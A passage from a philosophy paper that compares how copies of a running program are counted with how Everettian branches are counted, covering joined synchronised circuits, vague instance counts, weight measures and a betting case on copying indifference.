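If two servers in different rooms run the same program, there are two instances, however finely we describe the hardware. Sebens and Carroll observe that in classical physics the number of copies of an observer can't change unless the observers' own physical state changes, whereas on their view a distant measurement can add a copy of an observer without altering her. An operator can add an instance only by loading the program onto a machine and starting it. A counting rule therefore gives a clear answer for ordinary copying.

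A harder case involves two identical circuits that run the same deterministic program in perfect step, so that corresponding points always have the same voltage. An engineer joins each pair of corresponding points with a wire. No current flows through the wires because there is no voltage difference, and every component behaves exactly as before. Later the engineer cuts the wires. There are two instances of the program at the beginning and two at the end, but it isn't clear how many there are while the circuits are connected.

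The joined circuits could count as two instances of the program, because there were still two complete sets of components, each running every step. They could also count as one, because current could now flow between the sets if a part failed, so they no longer had the independence that Bostrom's theory requires. The engineer could have joined the circuits gradually, like the insulation in Bostrom's thought experiment, so there need not have been any moment when two instances became one.

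The number of instances can therefore be vague, but only within limits. Suppose a third, separate machine runs a matching instance throughout. Under equal counting, an instance's credence that it is on the third machine should be 1/3 if the joined circuits count as two instances and 1/2 if they count as one. Sebens and Carroll's swap argument can't be used to choose between these answers, because exchanging the third machine with one of the joined circuits would produce a different universe. Khawaja's first proposal would give a range from 1/3 to 1/2, which is narrow enough to guide many bets. Cutting the wires makes the number of instances definite, but no experiment would do the same for the number of Alice's branches. Khawaja's defence of counting is therefore more convincing for programs than for branches.

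Some classical quantities stay the same when circuits are joined and separated, as weight does when branches are regrouped. If each of the three machines contains a gram of copper, and we ignore the connecting wires, the two joined circuits contain two of the three grams before, during and after the connection. The third machine's share therefore stays 1/3. Current and power also add up in this way, but voltage does not, since two five-volt circuits joined in parallel still run at five volts.

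As we saw with size weight, such quantities can disagree, so someone has to choose. Everettians have a reason to choose amplitude, because it already helps determine what counts as a branch. Saunders notes that all the approximations in decoherence theory, including how much interference is negligible, rely on the size of amplitudes. The amount of copper in a circuit has no comparable role, because whether the circuit runs a program depends on its voltages and not on how thick its wires are.

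One could apply Saunders's method to hardware by dividing every machine into milligrams of copper and counting those. The ratios between the counts would not depend on the choice of unit. But each of Saunders's small branches contains a complete Alice, whereas a milligram of wire doesn't run a program. Slicing circuits lengthwise would give complete circuits, but counting them would measure how many instances the copper could support, not how many are running.

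### Copying that the program can't control

Wallace's other defence of branching indifference is that nobody can control how much branching occurs. Wilson doubted this. Mallah objects that it is irrelevant, because what we can control has no bearing on whether branching affects probabilities.

An operator can certainly control how many copies to make, but the program itself might not. Suppose a hosting service runs ten instances of a program on busy days and two on quiet days, and each kind of day is equally likely. The program can't influence this. Before it knows which kind of day is coming, someone offers it a bet that pays every instance $1 on a busy day and costs every instance $3 on a quiet one. If the program cares about the total, the bet is worth

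$$\tfrac12\times 10\times 1-\tfrac12\times 2\times 3=2$$

and it should accept. If it satisfies copying indifference, it ignores the number of instances, values the bet at ½ × 1 − ½ × 3 = −1, and should refuse. The program has no control over the copying, but how much it cares about the number of copies still determines what it should do.

The same would be true of Alice if her branches had a definite number. Lack of control is therefore a reason for indifference only if the number is also undefined, and the number of programs on separate machines is defined. Neither defence gives such a program a reason to be indifferent to being copied. At most, vagueness supports indifference to whether synchronised circuits are joined or separate. Someone who shares Bostrom's view can still reply that a thick circuit is clearly one instance and two distant circuits are clearly two, even if many cases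 in between are unclear.
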